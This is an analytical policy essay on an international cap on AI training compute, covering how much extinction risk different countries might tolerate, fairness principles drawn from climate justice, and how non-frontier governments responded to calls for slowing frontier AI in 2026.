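1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g₀/d)

Here g₀ is growth without AI, and d is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, including deaths and births. At a curvature of 2, a v of 6, growth of 2% and a d of 2%, this gives the 7.1% quoted above for the United States. A poorer country with a v of 4 and growth of 4% should accept only 6.7%. If its v were 1.5, at the bottom of the estimated range, it should accept 13%. Faster growth without AI makes the gamble less attractive, but a low v can outweigh that effect.

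A high birth rate also lowers the tolerable risk, because the planner counts people who are not yet born. If births were one percentage point higher in the American example, d would fall from 2% to 1% and the tolerable risk would fall from 7.1% to 4.8%. Many of the poorest countries have high birth rates.

Bostrom's models count only the interests of people alive today, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. He leaves the wider question, which includes future generations, to later work. Häggström objects that this lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies his results seem to favour. Häggström, who cares about future generations, thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to study and publish the narrower question first. The restricted view isn't an absurd description of politics, since governments spend far more on the living than on people centuries away. But that spending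 doesn't show that people would be indifferent to having no descendants.

People also care about living relatives. A grandmother with ten years left might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandson might want to hurry for her sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. That seems right for the timing of a cure, but grandmother and grandson may both also want the family to continue after they die. In that case, each would accept less risk than the model suggests.

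Placing more weight on the future can either lower or raise the risk a planner would accept. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption at a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91%, because a very large number of future people would live longer. So a planner who cares about the distant future might accept a very large risk if AI's medical benefits were large and lasting enough.

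### From tolerable risk to a preferred cap

A country with a higher tolerable risk should want a higher cap only if raising the cap would bring it further gains, and its tolerance matters only if raising the cap also adds risk. If the cap is below the danger level L, raising it slightly adds no risk, so every country that would gain anything, including the most cautious, should want it higher. If danger depends mainly on how carefully developers work, governments may learn little about the risk from the number of FLOP. If stronger models help defenders more than attackers, a higher cap could make people safer.

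Even where risk rises with the cap, gains may level off sooner in one country than in another. In this made-up example, both countries have a curvature of 1 and the same starting consumption as before.

| Cap (FLOP) | Risk of extinction | Gain, rich / poor | Expected welfare, rich | Expected welfare, poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0 | 20% / 20% | 6.18 | 4.80 |
| 10²⁵ | 1% | 50% / 30% | 6.34 | **4.83** |
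| 10²⁶ | 5% | 100% / 32% | **6.36** | 4.65 |

The poorer country would accept more risk than the rich one for a doubling of consumption, but it prefers the lower cap. Raising the cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would add four percentage points of risk and hardly increase the poorer country's income, perhaps because its people can't use the stronger models or because smaller ones already do most of what they need. If the country depended on stronger models to do the work of doctors and engineers it lacks, its gains might keep rising and it might want the highest cap.

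The choice between caps therefore depends on what each increase would add. A minister in a poorer country using Jones's argument would need to show that models between the two proposed limits, and not just AI as a whole, would raise incomes or save lives there.

### Putting other countries at risk

All of these calculations are about how much risk a country should accept for itself, but a lax cap puts everyone at risk. A country with 50 million people that pushed for a cap that carried a 10% chance of human extinction would expose its own citizens to 5 million expected deaths and the rest of the world to more than 800 million. Its government could find the gamble worthwhile if it counted only the 5 million. The same is true of a frontier state, whose gains might be larger and whose developers would create the danger.

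Estimates of what people would pay for their own safety can't show how much risk they are entitled to impose on others. Using the VSLs above that way would also have the ugly result that a death in a low-income country counts for about one sixtieth of a death in a rich one. The OECD normally recommends a different value for each country, but says a single value could be more suitable for a policy that affects several countries, such as one on air pollution or climate change. The case for a single value is even stronger for extinction risk, because no country can buy protection from it.

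Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to consent to the building of superintelligence. He doesn't require everyone's consent, since that would amount to a ban. The United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's people, so they could not meet that standard on their own. A poorer country could not meet it by citing its own high tolerance for risk, either.

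A government's choice may not match its citizens' interests. The officials who decide are often much richer than the average citizen, which by Jones's reasoning should make them more cautious. Bostrom similarly worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may keep postponing a launch that others would want. But officials who expect to share in a data centre's profits may accept more risk than their citizens would, because they have more to gain.

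## Can one cap level be fair to countries with different stakes?

A single treaty would bind countries that would accept different amounts of risk. The closest comparison is climate change, where governments and philosophers have argued for decades about what countries with unequal wealth and unequal responsibility owe each other. The most popular compromise there is to give poorer countries looser limits, but a compute cap differs from an emissions limit in a way that rules this out.

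### Why a cap can't be shared out like a carbon budget

The Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) describes the carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit as a single budget, in which whatever one country emits is no longer available to the others. Negotiators can give India a larger share of such a budget and France a smaller one without changing the effect on the climate, as long as the total stays the same.

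A training-compute cap limits the size of each run and leaves the number of runs open. A country that trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP uses up nothing that another country needs. The danger doesn't add up like emissions either. If one sufficiently large model could cause a catastrophe, what matters is the highest limit anywhere:

total emissions = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ

effective world cap = max(K₁, K₂, …, Kₙ)

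E is a country's emissions and K is its limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues likewise write that a breakout to superintelligence "by anyone, anywhere" can't be allowed to happen even once.

If a treaty held the United States and China to 10²⁴ FLOP but allowed poorer countries 10²⁶, the higher limit would become the limit for the world. American companies could rent computing power in one of the poorer countries, where a medium-sized data centre with 7,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ run in about five and a half months. The treaty could reserve the higher limit for local developers, but that wouldn't make a dangerous model any safer.

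Setting different compute limits for different countries would be safe if every limit were below the level at which training becomes dangerous, and it could help poorer countries catch up. But nobody knows what that level is, and if governments did know, they could let every country train up to it.

Some quantities in AI can be divided into shares. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes giving companies allowances for inference. A company that halved the energy it uses per operation could do twice as much computation with the same allowances. Governments could also ration large training runs, if each run carried a small independent chance of disaster. At 0.1% per run, ten runs would carry a total risk of about 1% and a hundred runs about 9.5%. Countries could then argue over their shares, as they do with carbon, but the MIRI draft sets no such quota.

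A cap on single runs is more like the temperature target in a climate treaty than like a national emissions quota. Simon Caney's *Distributive Justice and Climate Change* separates the question of how strict the target should be from who should bear the cost of meeting it, though Caney thinks the same general theory of justice should answer both. For a cap, only the cost can differ from country to country, and some of the principles in the debate are only about that cost.

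### Equal rules for all

In climate debates, equality often means an equal share of emissions per person. Bovens (2011) summarises the usual reason in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*: the atmosphere belongs to everyone. Equal shares per person make no sense for a cap on the size of a single training run. If the American limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, India's would be about 4 × 10²⁴ because it has about four times as many people, and Singapore's would be less than 2 × 10²².

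Equality therefore has to mean the same ceiling for every developer. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, an article on American controls over AI technology, draws on the philosopher Aaron James, who argues that trade should offer fair gains to everyone on a level playing field. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP passes the simplest version of this test, because it sets the same limit for an American company as for a Kenyan one. A cap at any other level would pass too, so equal treatment gives no reason to choose one level over another. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, and the four that include an outright ban set its threshold at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

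Identical rules may still be unfair. James argues that strict intellectual property rules are fair between developed countries but unfair to developing ones, which lose the chance of a fair gain. A cap at 10²⁴ would similarly set the same limit for everyone after American companies had already trained closed models with up to 500 times that much compute.

### Rights based on past use

Bovens defends "grandfathering", which gives larger emission rights to countries that emitted more in the past. His argument comes from John Locke, who held that people who work the land can claim it as their own. *Harvesting the flow, without dipping into the stock* (Mevis, 2011) reports on a lecture in which Bovens applied this to industrialised countries, which had invested in carbon-dependent economies. Locke added that the claim holds only as long as nobody is harmed.

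This principle would let developers keep the models they have already trained. The MIRI draft also allows this, but for practical reasons. The principle would be a reason against stopping American and Chinese companies at 10²⁴ FLOP, because they have built data centres for much larger runs.

However, that complaint is much weaker under Locke's condition. If runs above 10²⁴ are dangerous, they threaten other people and the claim lapses, and if they are safe, there is no reason to forbid newcomers from doing them. Past use matters more for carbon because the budget is scarce and somebody has to go without. It could matter for inference allowances for the same reason, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* would give OpenAI more of them than a newer company because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. A frontier company might argue that its experience makes its large runs safer, but that is a reason to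 license all competent developers, including new ones.

In *Climate Change and Ethics*, Hayward lists the main ethical objections to grandfathering: it could entrench existing inequalities and keep poorer countries underdeveloped by preventing them from tackling energy poverty. For AI, these objections apply most strongly to closed models. In *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, Meyer and Sanklecha (2017) also think Bovens's argument fails, but they defend grandfathering on other grounds.

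### Priority to the worst-off

In a thesis on sharing climate burdens, Alex McLaughlin allows for "subsistence emissions" even within a scarce carbon budget. The equivalent for AI would be to exempt poor countries from the cap, which fails for the reason above. Rich countries can offset a poor country's exempt emissions by cutting their own, but they can't offset a dangerous model trained under an exemption. Giving priority to the worst-off therefore has to mean either setting the cap for everyone with their interests in mind or compensating them.

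Which level it favours depends on how much the worst-off would gain and how exposed they are. Take the earlier example of a poor country that loses 15% of a year's income per person when a cap delays stronger models by three years. A higher cap would avoid the delay but add some risk. Suppose that people there have a VSL of 100 times their annual income, near the top of the range in the studies above. The higher cap leaves them better off if:

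0.15 × share of the gain that reaches them > 100 × added chance of being killed

The table shows the highest added risk that meets this condition, assuming that a survivable catastrophe would kill 3% of the country's people.

| Share of the gain that reaches them | Added risk, survivable catastrophe | Added risk, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 0.15% |
| One fifth | 1% | 0.03% |
| None | 0 | 0 |

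Priority to the worst-off favours the higher cap if the benefits reach the country and the added danger is small. It favours the lower cap if most of the benefits stay abroad or the country is badly exposed. With a death toll of 9% instead of 3%, the acceptable risk in the first row would fall from 5% to 1.7%. Giving extra weight to poor people's welfare changes none of these numbers, because the same people receive the gain and bear the risk. The extra weight matters only when a change in the cap would help the poor and hurt the rich, or the reverse. Counting survivors' lost income and future generations, which the calculation leaves out, would lower the acceptable risk.

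Irwin and colleagues give a reason to doubt the first row. They expect AI's economic benefits to be spread unevenly unless governments introduce new taxes on its use, because only countries that host the chips and the companies can tax them.

The main weakness of this principle is that no one can use it to judge a cap without numerical estimates. A frontier company could defend a lax cap, and a campaigner a strict one, both in the name of the world's poor. Neither has good evidence for how much of the gain would reach poor people.

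### Payment by those who created the risk

Climate negotiators know this as the polluter pays principle. Caney (2009) thinks it should play an important role in climate policy but has limitations and needs revising. Applied to AI, the principle means that the countries whose developers created the danger should cover what the cap costs everyone else. It can't be used to determine whether 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit.

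One crude way to divide the cost of compensating countries for lost income is by the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP that each country has developed. Epoch AI counts 33 such models, so the United States would pay 79%, China 12%, France 6% and Saudi Arabia 3%. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would fund the treaty organisation's regular budget, which would cover the cost of running the treaty but not other countries' lost income.

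The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* discusses three objections to making polluters pay: some emitters didn't know they were doing harm, many are dead, and some poor people can't live decently without emitting. Ignorance is a poor excuse for AI developers, whose leaders have warned of the danger themselves. Scher and colleagues quote a 2015 post in which Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Most of the developers are also still in business, and nobody has to train a frontier model to live decently. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, criticises Caney for failing to separate hard-to-avoid emissions from easily avoided ones, and training runs of this size are surely easy to avoid.

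A more important objection applies only to AI. Greenhouse gas emissions have already changed the climate, whereas the models trained so far may pose no risk of catastrophe. If the cap turned out to be overly strict, the frontier states would be paying for a danger their developers had not yet created, even though they had already given up more than anyone else. Supporters of compensation could instead base payments on ability to pay, so that rich countries pay regardless of who caused the problem. The United States would still pay heavily, but China would pay less than its role in AI suggests because its people are much poorer than Americans. Rich countries that had never trained a large model would also pay.

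### Consent of those exposed

The philosopher Laura Valentini argues that global economic systems are coercive and may not be justifiable to everyone subject to them, and The Cairo Review applies her work to AI. A cap would also be coercive, since under the MIRI draft, countries that refuse to join would lose chips and could also face economic sanctions. By Valentini's standard, a 10²⁴ cap is unfair if the United States and China impose it without reasons that other countries could accept. But having no cap may be unfair too, because it exposes the same people to a danger they haven't agreed to.

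Requiring every government's consent would give each one a veto, so the outcome would depend on whether training continued while they disagreed. If it continued until everyone accepted a cap, one enthusiastic government could put the whole world at risk. One cautious government could deny the benefits to all the others if training instead stopped until everyone accepted the risk. A majority vote, such as the one Häggström favours, avoids both problems but lets the majority risk the minority's lives.

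In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it would be safe. Under those terms, those who want to build it would have to win consent first. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way to carry out such a ban, but the conditions they suggest for lifting it don't include public approval.

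### A council of two

Choosing a cap fairly doesn't guarantee that the cap itself is fair, since even a fully representative assembly could pick a disastrous level. Two governments acting alone could also happen to pick the level that best serves everyone.

Besides changing the cap, the MIRI draft's council of the United States and China would set policy, appoint the director of the technical body that runs the treaty, and be able to veto that body's decisions. The council could act only by consensus, so either country could keep an overly strict cap in place for the whole world or block an exemption for medical technology that poorer countries wanted. The council could invite members it chose to join a debate, but they would have no vote. Member countries would need both governments' approval to buy chip-making equipment, although chip sales between members would normally be allowed.

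Scher and colleagues want the treaty to have few members because it can adapt faster when fewer countries have to approve a change. Speed does matter, because of the sudden jumps in algorithms described earlier. Scher and colleagues also argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, so it must suit both. They expect that other countries with significant power or influence over AI development may be added, and leave that to negotiation.

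But the draft already lets the director respond faster in an emergency, by changing the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the council must approve the change. A larger council would therefore have a month to deliberate. Adding members is a problem because the draft gives each of them a veto. The United States and China could keep their vetoes while the others voted by majority, for example on whether to raise the cap or grant an exemption. Scher and colleagues say their council emulates the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear safeguards, a body with 35 member countries.

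Wider representation would have practical benefits too. Abungu and colleagues cite a warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that global AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country or company. If so, the treaty needs willing cooperation everywhere, and governments that had a say in the rules would have more reason to cooperate. Their representatives would also know more than American or Chinese officials about whether stronger models were reaching their clinics and schools.

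In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would monitor safety and promote access to AI. Only countries that complied with its safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This would give poorer countries more reason to join than a ban alone, but not necessarily more power, since Belfield also proposes that a project led by the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs.

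Countries that want seats should ask early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some bargains are possible only before anyone knows who will end up with power. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share. A country with no prospect of winning can't offer that kind of deal, but it can offer cooperation on chips and data centres, which is probably most valuable before the frontier states have a monitoring system in place.

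### Which disagreements the facts could settle

If governments knew exactly how much compute was dangerous, much of the argument over the cap's level would end. They could set the cap just below that point, and no country would face a cap that was too strict or too loose. If they had good measurements of who benefits from stronger models and who would die in a catastrophe, they would know what priority to the worst-off requires and whether frontier developers had created a danger that their countries should pay for.

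If risk rises gradually with compute, though, countries could agree on all the facts and still want different caps. The same is true of limits on carbon emissions, because science can't determine which odds of meeting a temperature target to aim for. According to Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change figures cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the world can emit 840 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a 33% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, but only 420 billion for a 66% chance.

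Arguments for precaution depend on values as well as facts. Stephen Gardiner, whose work the encyclopedia also describes, would prioritize avoiding the worst outcome when three conditions hold: nobody can estimate the probabilities, people care greatly about not falling below a guaranteed minimum, and they care little about rising above it. A comfortable American may well care little about becoming richer, but someone living on $1,500 a year probably cares a great deal. Gardiner's argument therefore supports a low cap less strongly for the poorest people.

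Henry Shue's version doesn't require people to be indifferent to gains. He would act against a possible massive loss if its mechanism is well understood, the conditions for it are building up, and prevention doesn't cost too much given other important demands. Human extinction is clearly a massive loss. Experts disagree about whether AI is on course to cause it, and how much a strict cap would cost poor countries is uncertain. Research could reduce both uncertainties, but people would still have to decide how much cost is too much.

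No measurement could show whether past investment earns a country special rights, how much extra weight the poor should get when their interests conflict with those of the rich, or whether two governments are entitled to decide for everyone else. Someone who thinks they aren't would object to the council even if it chose the best possible cap.

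## What have governments and publics outside the leading AI countries asked for?

No government has had to say whether it would accept a compute cap, because nobody has offered one. The closest evidence is how governments responded in September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies called for slower frontier AI development. Most governments outside the leading AI countries asked for access to AI and a say in the rules. Few discussed whether frontier development should slow down, and those that did disagreed with one another.

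In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him, according to MK.

### The BRICS summit

On the same day, the leaders of BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted a 140-point declaration in New Delhi. An Indian news site reprinted it as *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026). In the main passage on AI, which appears in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), the leaders describe an "immense opportunity" for growth and want countries to cooperate to make AI resources more accessible. They put "mitigating potential risks" at the end of a list that also includes energy efficiency and science. Elsewhere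 they call for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem".

MK complained that the declaration offered no restraint on frontier development. This omission doesn't show that the leaders opposed restraint, because diplomats negotiate such texts for months and had almost certainly settled this one before Amodei published his essay.

The leaders also promised to carry out their 2025 statement on AI. D'Auria reported for the summit's Brazilian hosts that, under this statement, every country, whatever its stage of development, has a right to develop, use and benefit from AI. A strict cap would conflict with this right if the leaders meant it to include developing large models.

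Xi Jinping made a more specific offer the next day. China would help set up "a Brics AI open-source community", cooperate on large language models, run training courses and help other members build smart factories, according to The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all*. The offer's value depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish strong models. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid them to train another model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, so China would have less to share. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would let them use far more compute than that.

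China also called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety at a UN Security Council meeting in September, while the United States rejected global governance of AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). In October, China published a "Xiong'an Vision" that combines UN-centred regulation with more open-source help for developing countries, according to Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. Restricting AI and sharing open-source models are compatible only as long as the published models are harmless.

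South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, gave Amodei the clearest support at the summit. He backed external checks on AI companies and government oversight, and said people should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly". He also proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI (ITWeb, 2026). This could help governments estimate how much compute is dangerous, but Ramaphosa did not propose a limit on compute.

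### India's "no reason" to pause

On 21 September, sources in India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told the Press Trust of India that there was "no reason" to pause the country's AI research, because India isn't at the frontier. They said the government was focusing on applications and on models suited to Indian needs, according to CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*.

This was an anonymous briefing about India's own research. The sources didn't address whether the United States and China should stop, or whether India would accept a limit for itself. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, came closer to addressing the second question when he told the UN that each nation has a right to develop its own models. He would presumably object to a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would leave Indian developers little room to grow. A cap at 10²⁶ would let them use more than a hundred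 times as much compute as Sarvam's 2026 model did, so he might not object to that.

Indian commentators, who don't speak for the government, disagree with one another. Ravi Venkatesan, who founded a research institute in India, told CNA that slowing adoption is "neither feasible nor desirable" for the country. He thinks the danger for most Indian workers is that AI spreads too little. He added that restraint at home would hold back Indian firms while foreign ones kept selling AI to Indian customers. Both points seem right, but a worldwide training cap would also restrict foreign developers and would let everyone keep adopting existing models.

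Achyuta Ghosh of HFS Research, an advisory firm, worries that Indian companies could lose work to foreign competitors that automate faster. India's information technology and business services industry earned about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, so it has a lot to lose. But a worldwide cap would keep stronger models from those competitors too. Ghosh also told CNA that firms are already hiring fewer graduates, which gives some young Indians a reason to welcome a delay.

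MK wants India to push for a pause by opening talks with the United States, China and other leading countries on a temporary agreement. The agreement would place independent evaluators inside frontier companies, fix a review date, and set capability thresholds that trigger more testing or a halt. MK would pair this with wider access, public-interest computing and local-language systems, because a pause without them would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

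### Speeches at the United Nations

Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the UN General Assembly's debate in September, counted 128 delegations that raised AI, up from 5 four years earlier (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) summarises some of the statements. None of those it summarises mentions a limit on training compute, so the last column of the table is an inference.

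| Country | What its representative asked for or argued | Likely response to a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | takes calls for a slowdown seriously, provided that a few countries or companies don't end up controlling access | could accept one that guaranteed access |
| Türkiye | a UN convention on AI | would want all countries to negotiate it |
| Barbados | rules that every state has had a chance to shape | would want a say before anyone set the level |
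| DR Congo | a UN fund to build AI capacity | would ask for support in return |
| Bangladesh | technology transfer, skills and affordable access | would ask for support in return |
| India | each nation's right to develop its own models | would resist a low one |
| Nigeria | no surrender to "paranoia" about AI | would probably resist |
| Argentina | no regulation in advance of harm | would resist any |

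Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came closest to describing the choice a poorer country faces when he told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, was much less worried about the risk and spoke of what AI could do for health care, education and farming. Both countries are poor and populous, so income alone doesn't predict what a government will say about slowing down.

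Other speakers cared more about who writes the rules. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or have to follow standards they had little part in shaping. Outside government, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) called in July for an approach to AI led by the Global South. A government that gained this kind of influence could use it to argue for a strict cap or a lax one.

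Some rich countries that don't lead in AI favour more restraint. On 21 September, Finland and Norway appealed for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and asked governments to explore creating an international institution. They did not ask for a compute cap. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders supported the appeal at launch.

The demand for access isn't surprising, given that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South (Boechat, 2026, *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*). In November, the UN's independent scientific panel on AI advised countries to adapt existing technology to their own needs, which even a strict cap would mostly allow.

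### Amodei's condition

Amodei gave countries that fear gatekeeping a reason to do so. According to the Irish Times, he thinks governments should approach any global decision on pacing "in such a way that protects the lead of the US and its allies", especially in the near term. He also urged the US government to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

There is a case for this condition, because Chinese companies would soon catch up if the United States paused alone, and an American president is unlikely to sign an agreement that gives China the lead. Amodei accepts that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation.

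A fixed, uniform cap lets other countries catch up eventually, so the United States would need something more to keep its lead, such as tighter chip controls or a cap that fell as algorithms improved. A country outside the American alliance would then have trouble telling whether the frontier states had chosen a low cap because larger models were dangerous or because it held back competitors, since nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous.

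Amodei runs a company and doesn't make American policy, but President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, according to CNews. The Straits Times reported that in September he was also reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If a later American government wanted a cap, other countries would have good reason to ask whether it still aimed to keep the United States ahead.

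China's UN representative, Fu Cong, argued that resistance to global governance helps "some major powers", probably meaning the United States, to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. Dar, by contrast, fears that limits would protect the leaders. Both could be right, since a leading country benefits both from rules that bind its competitors and from having no rules that bind itself.

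### Four kinds of non-frontier state

In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, sort non-frontier states by their AI capability and by what their governments want from AI. They grade capability as low, medium or medium-high, using data on infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. They leave out "high" because almost no country in the Global South comes close to the United States or China in all these areas. They use national strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships to infer what governments want. The last column below applies their types to a strict cap, which they don't discuss.

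| Type | Examples | Main interest | What a strict cap would threaten most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal | using AI in farming, health and schools, with outside support | better foreign models |
| Rule-balancing | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore | flexibility between American, European and Chinese rules | that flexibility, and new base models to adapt |
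| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | their own models, computing power and standards | their own large models |
| External-embedding | Pacific islands, Caribbean states, some smaller Latin American countries | ready-made rules and technical help | better foreign models, with little power to object |

The types explain some of the September speeches. India, which has its own developers to protect, defended the right to build models. But Barbados, which under this scheme should mostly take its rules from elsewhere, demanded that every state help shape them. Countries in the sovereignty-shaping group also have different interests. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and American chips and might accept a cap that let them keep getting those chips, while India would care more about how high the cap is set. Cai and Guan call the two Gulf countries "capital-driven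 hub states" and treat all their classifications as temporary.

They doubt that the Global South will soon become a lasting bloc. They expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. They also argue that countries most need the ability to evaluate models, build datasets and get computing power, rather than a role in making the rules. That conclusion suits China, which offers open models and would hold one of the two seats on the MIRI draft's council. Barbados and South Africa also asked for a say in the rules.

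### The UN vote in November

On 24 November, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Its sponsors oppose a few countries and companies monopolising AI and want developing countries to have wider access to it, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Brazil, India and China voted for the resolution, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected.

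Russian outlets count 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. On either count, developing countries were divided. More than 130 of them belong to the UN's Group of 77, so at least fifty didn't vote for a text that called for giving them more access to AI. The sponsors, which included Russia, Belarus and North Korea, may have put some of them off.

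The Russian draft doesn't show that Western governments oppose wider access in principle. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that at a summit in India in February, 88 countries, including the United States and China, adopted a declaration that had broader access to AI resources as one of its themes. EconoTimes attributes the November split to disagreement over the UN's role. The full General Assembly was due to vote in December.

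The two frontier states, the United States and China, keep negotiating without the others. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that new American restrictions on AI chips had just caused more friction, and that the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every member can speak, isn't until May 2027. If the United States and China ever discuss a cap, they could easily settle its level before other countries have formally discussed it.

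### Public opinion

Ministers' speeches are poor evidence of what their citizens want. A search found no poll that asked people in several poorer countries about a limit on training compute. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) thinks public support for limiting AI development is plausible in the United States and Britain, where pollsters have asked, but notes that there is little data for most countries.

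Pollsters more often ask how people feel about AI in general. People in several middle-income Asian countries tend to sound more hopeful than Americans and Europeans, but they would not necessarily oppose a cap. Someone in Jakarta who says that AI does more good than harm may be thinking of a translation app, which a cap would not affect. She could still want to stop a company in California from training a model a thousand times larger. Someone in Ohio who fears for his job might not support a training cap, since his employer could replace him with a model that already exists.

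Online polls also miss most people in low-income countries, and the minority there who use the internet are probably richer and more urban. A more useful survey would reach people offline and state the trade-off. For example, it could ask whether they would wait three more years for better medical advice from AI in return for a smaller chance of a catastrophe, and whether their answer depends on who sets the limit.

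### What a state can bargain with

A government that expected to lose from a strict cap could ask for concessions in return for signing. How much it could get would depend more on what it could do outside the treaty than on how much it expected to lose.

If the United States and China capped their own training, better foreign models would arrive later for everyone, whether or not other countries signed. A poorer country's biggest loss would therefore be the same inside and outside the treaty. When deciding whether to join, it would compare only the things that its signature changes:

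lowest acceptable payment = value of training above the cap − cost of exclusion − value of the added safety

The cost of exclusion is what the country would lose if members cut off its chips or trade. The added safety is the country's own benefit from any reduction in risk that its signature brings. If the result is negative, the country should sign without payment. The frontier states should pay no more than the signature is worth to them. The amounts below are made up.

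| | Country with large data centres | Country with none |
|---|---|---|
| Value of training above the cap | $10 billion | 0 |
| Cost of exclusion | $6 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Value of the added safety | $1 billion | 0 |
| Lowest acceptable payment | $3 billion | none needed |
| Most that frontier states would pay | $20 billion | almost nothing |

If bargaining alone set the payments, countries would be paid for their power to disrupt the treaty, which the poorest mostly lack. The country with data centres can demand between $3 billion and $20 billion to sign, while the country without them gets nothing for signing, even if the delay to stronger models hurts its people far more.

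A country can also stay out of the treaty and benefit from the safety that others provide by accepting its limits. The MIRI draft would deny chips to such countries, which works well against a country that has yet to buy them but less well against one that already has a large stock or a supplier outside the treaty.

Finke studies a similar agreement, signed by China and the members of NATO, the Western military alliance. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to train AI models at the limit, the signatories might want to withdraw to stay ahead. Finke suggests requiring four months' notice for withdrawal, because builders have finished a frontier data centre in as little as about four months. Such a country could therefore threaten the agreement within months, and Finke expects the signatories to press countries like it to join.

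Formal vetoes give hold-outs more power. In November, the 128 countries in a UN convention on conventional weapons discussed rules for weapons that use AI to kill without human control. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The talks ended with only a plan to continue until 2028, and activists blamed Russia and the United States, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Under the MIRI draft, countries without a veto would have to rely on what they could withhold for influence.

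South Africa's foreign minister and the Congolese prime minister both linked AI to their countries' minerals at the UN. Shikoh Gitau, who runs the Kenyan technology company Qhala, described data, population and rare minerals as a "bargaining chip" in Lokmat Times' *Global South stakeholders identify key frictions and solutions for AI scaling* (2025). An export ban would cost the exporter money, though. It would also slow down chip-making, which supporters of a strict cap might not mind, so minerals give less leverage over them than over a country that wants to build data centres quickly.

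A threat to stay out also has to be believable. A government that says AI could kill everyone can't easily threaten to host a dangerous training run, so governments have a reason to play down the risk before negotiations start. There is no evidence that Nigeria or Argentina was doing so in September, but governments may not believe what they say about risk during a negotiation.

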